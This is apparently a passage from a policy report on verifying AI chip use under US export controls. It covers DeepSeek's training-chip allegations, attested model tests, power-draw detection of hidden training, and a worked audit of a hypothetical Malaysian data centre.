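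American officials say that some Chinese developers caught up by distilling American models. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quotes an unnamed senior Trump administration official as saying that DeepSeek's forthcoming model had probably relied on distilling models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar allegations. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3's comparatively weak cyber results support him. Those results are consistent with distillation, but Moonshot may instead have done less training on cyber tasks.

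The official told Reuters that the same DeepSeek model had been trained on banned Nvidia chips. Both claims could be true, but distillation makes the model's scores weaker evidence about the chips used to train it. The more DeepSeek learned from American models, the less computing power of its own it needed to reach those scores.

### From training compute to chips

Even an exact figure for training compute wouldn't identify the chips, because twice as many could do the job in half the time.

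DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is a good example because the company published unusually full figures. Its technical report gives 37 billion active weights, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800s. Moolenaar's letter quotes the same number of hours from Nvidia's internal records. The approximation above gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing by the claimed hours gives about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, which is a third of the H800's peak on 16-bit numbers, or about a sixth of its peak on the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Either fraction is plausible, so the claimed hours are consistent with the model's published size.

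But the H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips and the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic, so the calculation would give the same result for H100s, which Nvidia could not sell to China. The hours in DeepSeek's report also cover only V3's final training, not earlier research and experiments, so they don't show how many chips the company had.

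V4 leaves even more room for doubt. The smaller version, V4-Flash, has about 13 billion active weights, and Quartz (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained both versions on more than 32 trillion tokens. These figures imply at least 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute for V4-Flash. About 2,000 H100s or 880 of Nvidia's newer B200s could have done this in 36 days at 40% utilisation. An inspector can count the published weights, but she has to trust DeepSeek's token count.

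### Which chips trained DeepSeek's V4?

In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, a generation that includes the B200. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (2025), the servers had allegedly gone first to data centres in south-east Asia, where Nvidia and its partners checked them, before smugglers took them apart and moved them to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers" and called the idea "far-fetched".

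The official who spoke to Reuters in February 2026 went further, saying that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells and that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek didn't respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. The official was probably talking about V4, although Reuters expected the model as soon as the following week and V4 didn't appear until 24 April.

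According to Virginia Business, the official also predicted that DeepSeek would claim to have used Huawei's chips. When V4 came out, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors to train the model. This fits the prediction, but DeepSeek would have said the same thing if it had really used them.

Other reports differ on how DeepSeek used Nvidia and Huawei chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* states that DeepSeek still trained the model on Nvidia chips, while Huawei confirmed that its systems could run it. Quartz says that Huawei acknowledged a role for its processors, but that the split between the two makers is unknown. Cheng's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, notes that DeepSeek's technical paper included both Nvidia and Huawei chips in its hardware validation. Validating a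 method on both makers' chips does not show that DeepSeek trained the whole model on either.

The model itself contains little evidence of which chips DeepSeek used. The official told Reuters that DeepSeek would probably remove technical indicators of its use of American chips. One possible indicator is the format of the weights. V4-Flash stores many of them as 4-bit numbers, and Blackwell was Nvidia's first generation with hardware for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. But a developer can convert weights to this format on other chips, and the AMD accelerators that ran V4-Flash have no such hardware. CAISI ran V4 Pro on Nvidia's H200 and B200, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how V4 models were trained further on Huawei's chips. Because chips from all three makers can run V4 models, a benchmark result can't identify which maker's chips DeepSeek used.

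Proof that a Chinese company used Nvidia chips would not prove smuggling either. DeepSeek probably has a stock of older Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder, and Chinese companies could rent newer ones abroad before the November rule. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell cited accounts of the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and ByteDance training models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

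DeepSeek's account of V3 is therefore plausible, and Nvidia's records repeat its main figure, but no public evidence establishes which chips trained V4. The Blackwell allegation names a region and a type of chip, so investigators could confirm or refute it with delivery records, serial numbers or an inspection in Inner Mongolia, though not with more capability tests.

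## How could test results be tied to the chips that ran the model?

The most direct way to tie a test result to a chip is to run the test inside a protected area of the server's hardware. The hardware then signs a record of the weights, the test, the score and the chip. Researchers have built this for a server with one H100. But the record covers only the chips that took part, and only while the test lasted. To find out what the rest of a data centre is doing, a verifier needs other methods, such as re-running samples of the declared work, tapping the network or measuring power draw. Researchers have tried most of these only on small systems or in simulation.

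### A signed test, step by step

Suppose the operator in the Malaysian example declares that some of its chips run a customer-service model for the bank, and the official wants to know how good that model is at finding software flaws. Two prototypes provide most of the steps she would need. They are described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) and *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026).

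The operator first computes a hash of the weights, which is typically 256 bits long regardless of the file's size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The operator can therefore publish the hash without revealing the weights, and is then committed to that file. However, legitimate changes also alter the hash, including fine-tuning and *quantisation*, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Schnabl and colleagues handle quantisation by doing it inside the protected area, which signs a statement linking the old hash to the new one.

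The protected area relies on *confidential computing*, hardware features that encrypt a program's memory and isolate it from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter it. In the prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues, the protected program runs on an Intel processor. It requests a signed attestation from the H100 and sets up an encrypted channel to that chip, which stops the operator from switching chips partway through.

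The program then loads the weights and hashes them itself, because an operator who did the hashing could commit to one file and test another. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor encrypts the test questions before sending them, so the operator never sees them. The program outputs only a total score, and the auditor never sees the weights.

Finally, the hardware signs a record. For a capability test, the version by Chantasantitam and colleagues covers:

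record = signature over {type of operation, challenge, h(weights), h(tokeniser), h(test data), h(score), chip attestation}

Here h means a hash, the tokeniser is the software that splits text into tokens, and the challenge shows the record is fresh. A verifier checks the signature, compares the software and firmware with reference values from Intel and Nvidia, and compares the hashes with those she expects.

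Their protocol stops there. The official would also need to look up the chip's certificate in a register of chips and owners, which BIS doesn't have. With that step added, this is what she would learn and whom she would have to trust:

| Step | What it establishes | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Any later change to the file will show | The hash function |
| Chip attestation | A genuine chip with approved firmware took part | Nvidia's keys and reference values |
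| Protected test | The agreed test ran on the committed weights | Intel's and Nvidia's hardware, the test software, and the server's physical security |
| Signed record | The weights, test, score and chip belong together | The secrecy of the signing keys |
| Look-up in the register | The chip belongs to the declared owner | Whoever keeps the register |

The register would show who owns the chip but not prove where it is now, so confirming its location would still require a delay measurement or a site visit.

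### What the prototypes cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on Amazon's cloud, in protected areas of ordinary processors rather than AI chips. They tested a quantised version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, using 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 cost of running the unquantised model on an ordinary Nvidia chip, and was about 110 times slower. The quantised model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original. On AI chips that support confidential computing, the researchers expect the cost to fall to as little as five times that of ordinary processing.

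The later prototype suggests this was too pessimistic. Chantasantitam and colleagues report that measuring and signing added less than 11% to the running time of common operations, with models of up to 8 billion weights. Hashing a large dataset can add much more. When they computed statistics on a collection of books that fitted in protected memory, hashing took only about three seconds of a job lasting more than five hours, but when the program had to read the books from disk and hash each record as it arrived, the job's running time rose from about 332 minutes to 577.

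Those figures leave out the cost of confidential computing itself, because the comparison machine was already using it. Estimates of that cost vary:

- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1–3% when answering requests on B200s with well-configured software, but 30–40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure.
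- *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that an H100 under load processed 11.5–20.2% less.
- *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites a loss of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

The second estimate is probably the safest to use for the Malaysian H100s. A 20% loss hardly matters during a test that lasts an afternoon, but if the chips had to stay in protected mode permanently, the operator would lose the output of up to 400 of its 2,000 chips.

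### How far to trust the hardware

Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security claims, including swapping the AI chip, which the operator could attempt because it owns the building. They checked the protocol with software that searches for logical flaws, but that check assumes the hardware works as specified.

Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat current versions of confidential computing. They note that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly got past the hardware security of leading companies, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing products, though the count also depends on how hard each company looked. Chipmakers can't repair some flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

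One partial remedy is to repeat the test on hardware from several makers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that a verifier can then rely on whichever maker she trusts, but that the weights and questions are only as secret as the least secure product allows. For one data centre, it might be simpler for inspectors to watch the server during the test.

The official would still be observing very few chips. If the test used one server with eight H100s, they would know what 0.4% of the data centre's chips were doing, and only during the test.

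### Re-running samples of the work

A signed test also doesn't show how the developer made the model, which matters when a licence depends on who ordered the training or how much computing it took. The training records in Shavit's design are meant to show this. The developer saves the weights at regular checkpoints and records the data and code used between them. An inspector picks some of these intervals at random, loads the weights from the start of each, repeats the training and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The chips' own snapshots link the record to particular hardware.

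Sampling keeps this affordable. If a fraction *f* of the intervals is false and the inspector re-runs *k* of them at random, then:

probability of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 5% of the training intervals are false, checking 60 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If each interval is one ten-thousandth of the training, the check means repeating 0.6% of it. For a model the size of GPT-3, a server with eight H100s would need about a week to do this at 40% utilisation.

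The formula holds only if a false interval fails when someone repeats it. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might construct a record that passes even though the training didn't happen as described. They list testing for such records as an open research problem.

An honest interval might fail too, because computers round their results and the order of operations affects the rounding. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding 100.4, 0.4 and 0.5 while rounding each result to a whole number. Starting from the left gives 101 and then 102. Adding the last two numbers first gives 1, and the total is then 101. AI chips do billions of such additions and may order them differently from run to run, so an inspector has to accept small differences. If she accepts differences that are too large, cheating could go undetected.

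A later paper, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), builds this tolerance into its method. It divides fine-tuning and everyday use of a model into blocks, each with hashes of its data. A customer reruns some of the blocks in a protected environment. The hashes must match exactly, to show that nobody altered the records, but the computed numbers only need to agree within a tolerance.

*DiFR* (2025) focuses on a model's answers. A language model normally assigns a probability to every possible next token and uses a random number to choose one. If the operator and the verifier agree on the *seed* that generates the random numbers, the verifier can repeat the choice and should nearly always get the same token. The method detected both simulated software errors and the use of quantised models, and it requires no extra work from the operator. It could let the official check that the bank's customers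 are receiving answers from the model she tested, provided she can run its weights on trusted computers.

Finding such computers is a separate problem. Baker and colleagues propose a small *trusted cluster* that the two sides would secure jointly. The verifier would supply and run the chips, while the operator would control everything that left the room so that the verifier couldn't take the weights.

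### Recognising a chip from its answers

The rounding differences that get in the way of re-running also provide evidence about hardware, because each type of chip has its own pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on the numerical scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Their main test with a known language model covered 18 combinations of three types of Nvidia chip, two number formats and three versions of the software for one part of the calculation. After 256 requests, the classifier named the right combination 83.9% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. Accuracy was 100% in one number format but about 64–74% in the other.

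The classifier did better in a set-up closer to commercial practice, distinguishing 16 combinations on rented servers with 99.1% accuracy. It did much worse on language models it had not been trained on. In those tests it only had to identify which of four number formats was used, not which chip, and its average accuracy ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

An inspector who knows the model could use this to test a claim such as "these answers come from H100s". It might expose an operator that forwards requests to another data centre with different chips. But it identifies only the type of chip, so it can't match an answer to a serial number in a register. Chips with very similar designs gave identical results, and the H100 and the H800, the version made for the Chinese market, may well do the same. The pattern also changes with the number of requests a chip handles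 at once, and an operator could obscure it by adding noise. The method identifies the type of chip that runs the model today, so it couldn't settle which chips trained DeepSeek's V4.

### Accounting for the remaining chips

Attested tests and re-running deal with work the operator has declared. To find undeclared work, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes *compute accounting*. The data centre keeps a list of everything its chips do, the verifier checks samples from the list, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

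The Malaysian data centre has 1.44 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the official can account for 97% of them, the remaining 43,200 would supply about 6 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation, or a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. That would be good evidence against a large hidden training run. But fine-tuning a small model on one dangerous subject might take only 29 chip-hours, as calculated earlier, and she would have to account for about 99.998% of the total to rule that out. Accounting for chip-hours therefore works far better for enforcing rules about large amounts of computing than rules about purpose.

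Network taps are one way to check the list. Baker and colleagues suggest devices that record a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or single chips. A verifier would compare this sample with the traffic the declared work should produce. Trusted computers could also repeat some of that work from the recorded inputs to check whether the outputs match. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but those connections are proprietary and often share a package with the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign them.

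A tap is easier to install where the data centre connects to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device there that would fingerprint all data entering and leaving, and focuses on traffic from models answering customers' requests. The device is meant to make it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the data centre, though it wouldn't directly prevent the work itself.

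A verifier could also limit the traffic instead of recording it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow one to everything else. A connection of about 40 kilobytes a second could carry 10,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes per token. In ordinary training across several groups of chips, the groups exchange a correction for every weight after each batch. For a model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, that is 20 gigabytes, which would take nearly six days over the same connection. Developers can compress these exchanges or make them less often, which would reduce the delay. The limit also would not slow training that fits inside one group. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s could finish the 29-hour fine-tuning job in about 14 minutes.

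Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the proposed devices that would sit beside the chips and issue receipts for a model's work, could do some of this checking automatically. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that they examine clock cycles, power use and the number of chips involved, without the developer having to change anything. A language model running locally could also read the logs and look for signs that the work had been disguised. But an operator could keep adjusting forbidden work until the device accepted it. Some versions would also refuse to run work that broke the rules, which would give whoever sets those rules considerable power over the data centre.

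### Telling training from other work by its power draw

Training a model on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as processing it, because the chip also has to work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change. It then updates the weights. These phases leave a pattern in the chip's power draw, which four studies from 2026 use to detect training.

Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and trained a classifier that distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognize them. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training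 that used several chips. Detection fell to 43–87% against new disguises designed by somebody who had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

A false-positive rate of about 3% per 30-second recording means that if all 2,000 Malaysian chips were only answering requests, about 60 would look like training in any one window. An inspector would have to raise the threshold or wait for repeated alarms. The results also assume that the readings are genuine, but the readings currently pass through software that the operator controls.

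Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoid that assumption by clamping a current probe around the chip's power cables. They made 930 five-second recordings of an H200 running 17 models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, running a model and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They also tried four methods of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. After they trained the classifier on some disguises, it caught at least 99% of training hidden by three of the methods and 48–88% of training hidden by the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip when the weights change raised that last figure to at least 98%. Because they tested only one H200, it's not clear how well the method would work on other chips.

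These classifiers need examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor built only from recordings of declared work on one H200, which flags anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained training, and detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 2,000 chips would produce about 230 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably. The test also used a tiny model, with 168 million weights.

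Kimpson also found that the method depends on a trustworthy reference recording. If the inspector forgets to record one kind of declared work, the monitor sounds an alarm almost constantly, so she will notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips run during the recording.

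A probe on every chip would be intrusive and expensive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, ask whether one meter on a building's power supply could detect training instead. In large training runs, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the power draw of the whole group rises and falls. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found avoided detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a day the method still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing. All the power data was simulated, so the results need confirmation in a real data centre. The method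 would also flag other work with a similar rhythm.

Such an alarm would contradict a declaration that the chips are used only to answer the bank's customers, but the official couldn't tell from it who the new model was for.

### The six layers, and what could be used now

Baker and colleagues organise such checks into six *layers*, three that use technology and three that rely on people. Each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself once fully built, so using several would provide redundancy. The assessments in the right-hand column combine Baker and colleagues' judgement with the results above.

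| Layer | What belongs to it | Could a regulator use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Attested tests, signed records of workloads | Attested tests of a single model, yes. Complete records of all work, no |
| Network taps | Comparing traffic with declared work, some flexible guarantees | Not to account for all of a data centre's work |
| Physical sensors | Power measurement, combined with re-running samples | Only as a trial |
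| Whistleblowers | Protected and rewarded reports from staff | Yes, but with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Questioning staff about what the chips do | Yes, but with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications, hacking | Yes, for states that have the means |

Recognising chips from their answers isn't one of the layers. It could support the others when the inspector knows the model.

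The parts for attested tests are already on sale. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Nvidia made confidential computing on the H100 generally available in June 2024, and the H200 and Blackwell chips also have it. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used some of this technology to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask for an attested test as part of a licence application. But it couldn't yet rely on technology alone to show that a data centre does nothing else, because operators could probably get around the technical layers for now, according to Baker and colleagues.

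### Copies of the weights

After a successful test, somebody can copy the weights to unregistered chips. The signed record would remain valid, because it describes an event on one server and the copy leaves no trace there. If the developer has published the weights, as DeepSeek did with V4, copying can't be prevented, and the official learns from the test only what anybody with a suitable server can do.

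When a model's weights are secret, a verifier can at least slow down copying. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers a thief inside the data centre who hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. A separate server regenerates the answers using a shared seed, as in *DiFR*, and flags any that the model would have been unlikely to produce. With one 30-billion-weight model, the thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic to smuggle out weights, and the check wrongly flagged one in 10,000 cases. This would lengthen the time needed to copy out a one-terabyte model from a day to more than 200 days.

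This defence works better against thieves than against the operator, who can carry the weights out on a disk. The regulator would then depend on guards, cameras or a whistleblower.

### Use after the test

Even if the weights never leave, a signed test result doesn't record what people do with the model afterwards. The operator could load a different model an hour later, or keep the same one and give access to a new customer.

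Schnabl and colleagues partly address the change of model. In their design, the protected environment can sign every answer, linking it to the question, the model and the model's test result. A customer of the bank could then prove that a reply came from the tested model. But signing some answers doesn't show that the chips produced no others. Baker and colleagues outline how chips might be made to sign a record of everything they run, so that the operator couldn't skip or delete an entry. That would require security features that the operator can't switch off.

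The official could learn from a complete record of this kind which models had run and when, but to learn what they were used for, she would need to see the questions or know who asked them. The hospital's questions would include patients' medical details. She would have to read the questions, or agree with the operator on software that searches them in a protected environment and reports only whether it found a prohibited use. Neither prototype includes such software, and it would have as much trouble as a human reader working out the purpose of a request to translate a delivery schedule.

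## What would a combined check look like at one data centre?

A combined check would mostly help a regulator decide what to ask for next, and would rarely prove a violation. The invented case below applies the methods described so far. Its result depends heavily on how quickly training methods improve, which nobody knows well.

A data centre in Malaysia, larger than the one in earlier examples, has 10,000 H100s. The operator declares that a restricted company, an online retailer with a parent in Shanghai, rents 700 of them and has spent 90 days training a language model. The other 9,300 serve customers with no tie to a restricted country. At 15,832 TPP each, the 700 chips supply about 11.1 million TPP, and another 58 would take the total past the US threshold of 12 million.

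The BIS official wants to know whether the declaration is true. Suppose, generously, that she has a register of the chips' serial numbers, the operator's logs and bills, and a signed test result for the retailer's model.

### Are the chips there?

She draws 60 serial numbers at random from the register and asks to see those chips. The formula for sampling training records works here too. If 5% of the chips are missing, the chance of finding at least one gap is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The size of the data centre hardly matters, so 60 checks would work about as well at a site with 100,000 chips. Small diversions are much harder to find:

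| Chips missing from 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 60 finds a gap | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 29 |
| 500 | 95% | 59 |
| 100 | 45% | about 300 |
| 58 | 29% | about 500 |

The last row matters because the operator could move 58 chips to a linked site and let the retailer use them there. That would put the retailer over the threshold, and a sample of 60 would probably not reveal the move. If the operator gave the retailer 58 more chips without moving them, even a complete inventory would show nothing wrong.

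The official has to sample from the register, because chips picked from the racks are by definition present. She also has to pick the chips one at a time. H100s usually sit eight to a server, and a smuggler would probably take whole servers. If she saved time by checking all 64 chips in eight random servers, she would have only a 34% chance of finding a missing server.

Dummy chips would also weaken the check. If the operator had replaced the 500 missing chips with dummies and she recognised only half of those she saw, her chance of catching at least one would fall from 95% to 78%.

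A gap can also have an innocent cause. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, an honest operator would swap about 45 of its 10,000 chips a year. If the register were a year out of date, a sample of 60 would include at least one swapped chip about 24% of the time. The operator should then be able to produce the repair record.

### How much computing did the retailer get?

For this, the official needs the audit of logs and bills that Avellar and Grunewald propose, which they call a compute provisioning audit. As a consistency check, the cloud provider compares the sum of all jobs with the chip-hours it billed. The declared rental, at an assumed 40% utilisation, gives:

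10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) seconds × 700 chips ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) calls this kind of figure theoretical because it comes from the number of chips and the rental time. An empirical figure would use measurements such as the chips' activity counters, memory traffic or power draw. Both figures are upper limits for any single job, since the retailer may have run several.

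The same paper rates billing data as very difficult for customers to alter, which is reassuring when the customer is the suspect. But the scheme relies on the cloud provider to help the regulator, and here the provider may be lying.

The official can test the operator's logs with the compute accounting described earlier. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips have 21.6 million chip-hours, of which the retailer's declared share is 1.5 million. To hide 58 extra chips for the whole period, the operator would have to disguise about 125,000 chip-hours as idle time, repairs or another customer's work. That is only 0.6% of the total, so the official would have to account for more than 99.4% of all chip-hours to rule out the deception. If the retailer had the extra chips for one weekend, the official would have to account for nearly 99.99%.

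She would also examine the work of many customers who have nothing to do with the dispute. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes combining receipts for every workload, while protecting customers' privacy, to prove that no workload contributed to a forbidden training run.

Separating customers physically would be simpler. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing for restricted companies apart from the rest. If the retailer's 700 chips were on a network with no connection to the other 9,300, the official could be fairly confident that no training run used both groups. She would still have to look for a second block of chips rented to the retailer under another name.

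The retailer could also split the run between providers, for example by training for 45 days in one data centre and then moving the weights to another, so that neither provider would see the total. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore recommends that providers record the speed available to each customer as well as the total, because an unusually high speed is visible even during part of a run. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

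### Does the model fit the declared computing?

The signed test shows that the retailer's model performs as well as one that took 10^25 FLOP to train a year earlier. The new model probably needed less, because training methods improve. How much less depends on the assumed rate of improvement:

| Yearly improvement | Training compute needed | H100s for 90 days | Are 700 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
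| 2.3-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,430 | No |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,070 | No |
| 4.6-fold | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 700 | Just |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 540 | Yes |

If the improvement is threefold, the declared chips look too few, and the retailer may have used enough to need a licence. If it is sixfold, the central estimate from Ho and colleagues, the declaration looks fine. But their range of uncertainty covers every row of the table.

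Other research would make the official more suspicious. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold over ten years, which averages 2.3-fold a year, slower than the 2024 estimate of 2.8-fold.

But a ten-year average may be a poor guide to the past year. The 2025 paper attributes 72% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of computing, to one design change, the move from LSTMs (an older kind of neural network) to transformers, which most language models now use. Most of the remaining gain came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The gain also depends on the size of the training run, and at 10^16 FLOP it could be as little as 20-fold over the decade.

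The figure for the available computing is also uncertain, because it assumes 16-bit numbers. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, with no change in its TPP. If the retailer trained with 8-bit numbers, its 700 chips could supply 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 31% utilisation, which would be enough even at threefold improvement.

Repeated calculations could shift the result the other way. Chips often redo part of their work during training to save memory, so Baker and colleagues distinguish the *model FLOP* that training requires from the *hardware FLOP* that the chips perform. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared as 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If the 40% utilisation included a similar share of repeated work, the useful total would be only about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the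 700 chips would look too few even with a sixfold improvement.

Even a real shortfall might be legal. The threshold limits processing speed, so the retailer could have reached 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP without crossing it by using the same 700 chips for 138 days instead of 90. It could also have started from a published model, in which case somebody else did much of the training. BIS adds up TPP at one data centre or across linked ones, so the retailer could apparently rent 700 chips from each of two unconnected operators without either operator needing a licence under the new threshold.

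### What does an alarm mean?

Suppose that 2% of operators cheat, and that a check catches 80% of the cheats but also flags 10% of honest operators. These figures are invented, and there don't seem to be published trials that would supply real ones for a check like this. Among 1,000 operators, 20 would be cheating and 980 would be honest. The expected results are:

| Result | Cheats | Honest operators | Chance that such an operator is cheating |
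|---|---|---|---|
| One check raises an alarm | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Two independent checks both raise an alarm | 12.8 | 9.8 | 57% |
| One check raises an alarm, but another doesn't | 3.2 | 88.2 | 3.5% |

After one alarm, the operator is still probably honest, because honest operators far outnumber cheats. A second independent alarm makes cheating slightly more likely than not. But if the official waits for both alarms before acting, she will miss about seven of the 20 cheats. If she acts on either alarm, she will catch about 19 of them but also investigate 186 honest operators.

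Fewer false alarms would help her more than a higher catch rate. If the check caught every cheat, an alarm would mean a 17% chance of cheating. If it still caught 80% but flagged only 1% of honest operators, an alarm would mean a 62% chance. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, given what can happen to a customer falsely reported to a regulator.

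The building-wide power meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated wouldn't help much here, even though its false-alarm rate was only 1%. The retailer is training openly, so the meter could raise an alarm about work that the operator has already declared. The official would need a separate meter for the other chips, and the customers using those chips would need to have declared that they weren't training anything.

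The 57% figure also assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that an honest operator that sets off one alarm is no more likely than any other honest operator to set off the second. This is doubtful here. If the second check is another capability test, a customer with unusually good training methods will seem to have too few chips on both. If the official compares logs with bills, both come from the operator's own systems, so an error in one may carry over to the other.

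Suppose that, for reasons like these, the second check flags half of the honest operators that the first one flagged, instead of a tenth. Both checks would then flag 49 honest operators and 12.8 cheats, so an operator flagged by both would have only a 21% chance of being a cheat.

An operator could also evade several checks at once. If it can falsify its usage logs, it can probably falsify power readings that pass through the same computers. The official would do better to combine evidence from different sources, such as serial numbers that an inspector has read and electricity bills from the power company. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. A government could compare those disclosures with customs and electricity records.

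Even a 10% false-alarm rate looks optimistic for the performance check. If the official assumes threefold improvement when sixfold is equally likely, she has roughly an even chance of flagging an honest operator in this position. If the check flagged half of all honest operators, an alarm would raise the probability that an operator was cheating from 2% to about 4%, even if the check caught every cheat.

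### What happens next?

If all 60 chips were present but the performance result is doubtful, that would justify some questions but not a penalty. The easiest questions are when the rental began, which number format the retailer used, and whether it started from a published model.

After that, the official could ask for the training records. If they show a model with 40 billion active weights trained on 7 trillion tokens, the approximation used earlier gives:

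6 × (40 × 10^9) × (7 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The 700 chips would then have been enough, and she would no longer have to guess how quickly training methods improve. She would still have to check the number of tokens by re-running random parts of the training.

If the operator refused to cooperate, BIS would have some leverage without proving a past violation. It could refuse any licence the operator needs for new chips, or use the authority Avellar and Grunewald describe to attach conditions on cloud access. WilmerHale explains that the new rule also lets BIS tell individual companies that they need a licence to supply specified items to certain persons or destinations. According to National Law Review, BIS can do this when there is an "unacceptable risk" that the items will go to the restricted use. BIS would have to judge whether a 14% or a 57% chance of cheating is unacceptable.

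If the operator cooperated and every check passed, the official could be fairly confident that no large share of the chips was missing and that the training run fitted on 700 chips. She would also know how well the model performs. The retailer says it built the model to answer shoppers' questions, but it could give a copy to an army's supply office without changing any of her results.

### Is the recommender system really one?

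Suppose the audit also finds 300 chips rented to another subsidiary of the same Shanghai parent. If BIS counts the two companies together, these chips and the retailer's 700 would exceed the threshold. The operator replies that the 300 chips run only a commercial recommender system, which the rule exempts. But the exemption may not cover them while a related company trains a language model on the other 700, because WilmerHale describes it as applying when the data centre provides computing only for such a recommender system.

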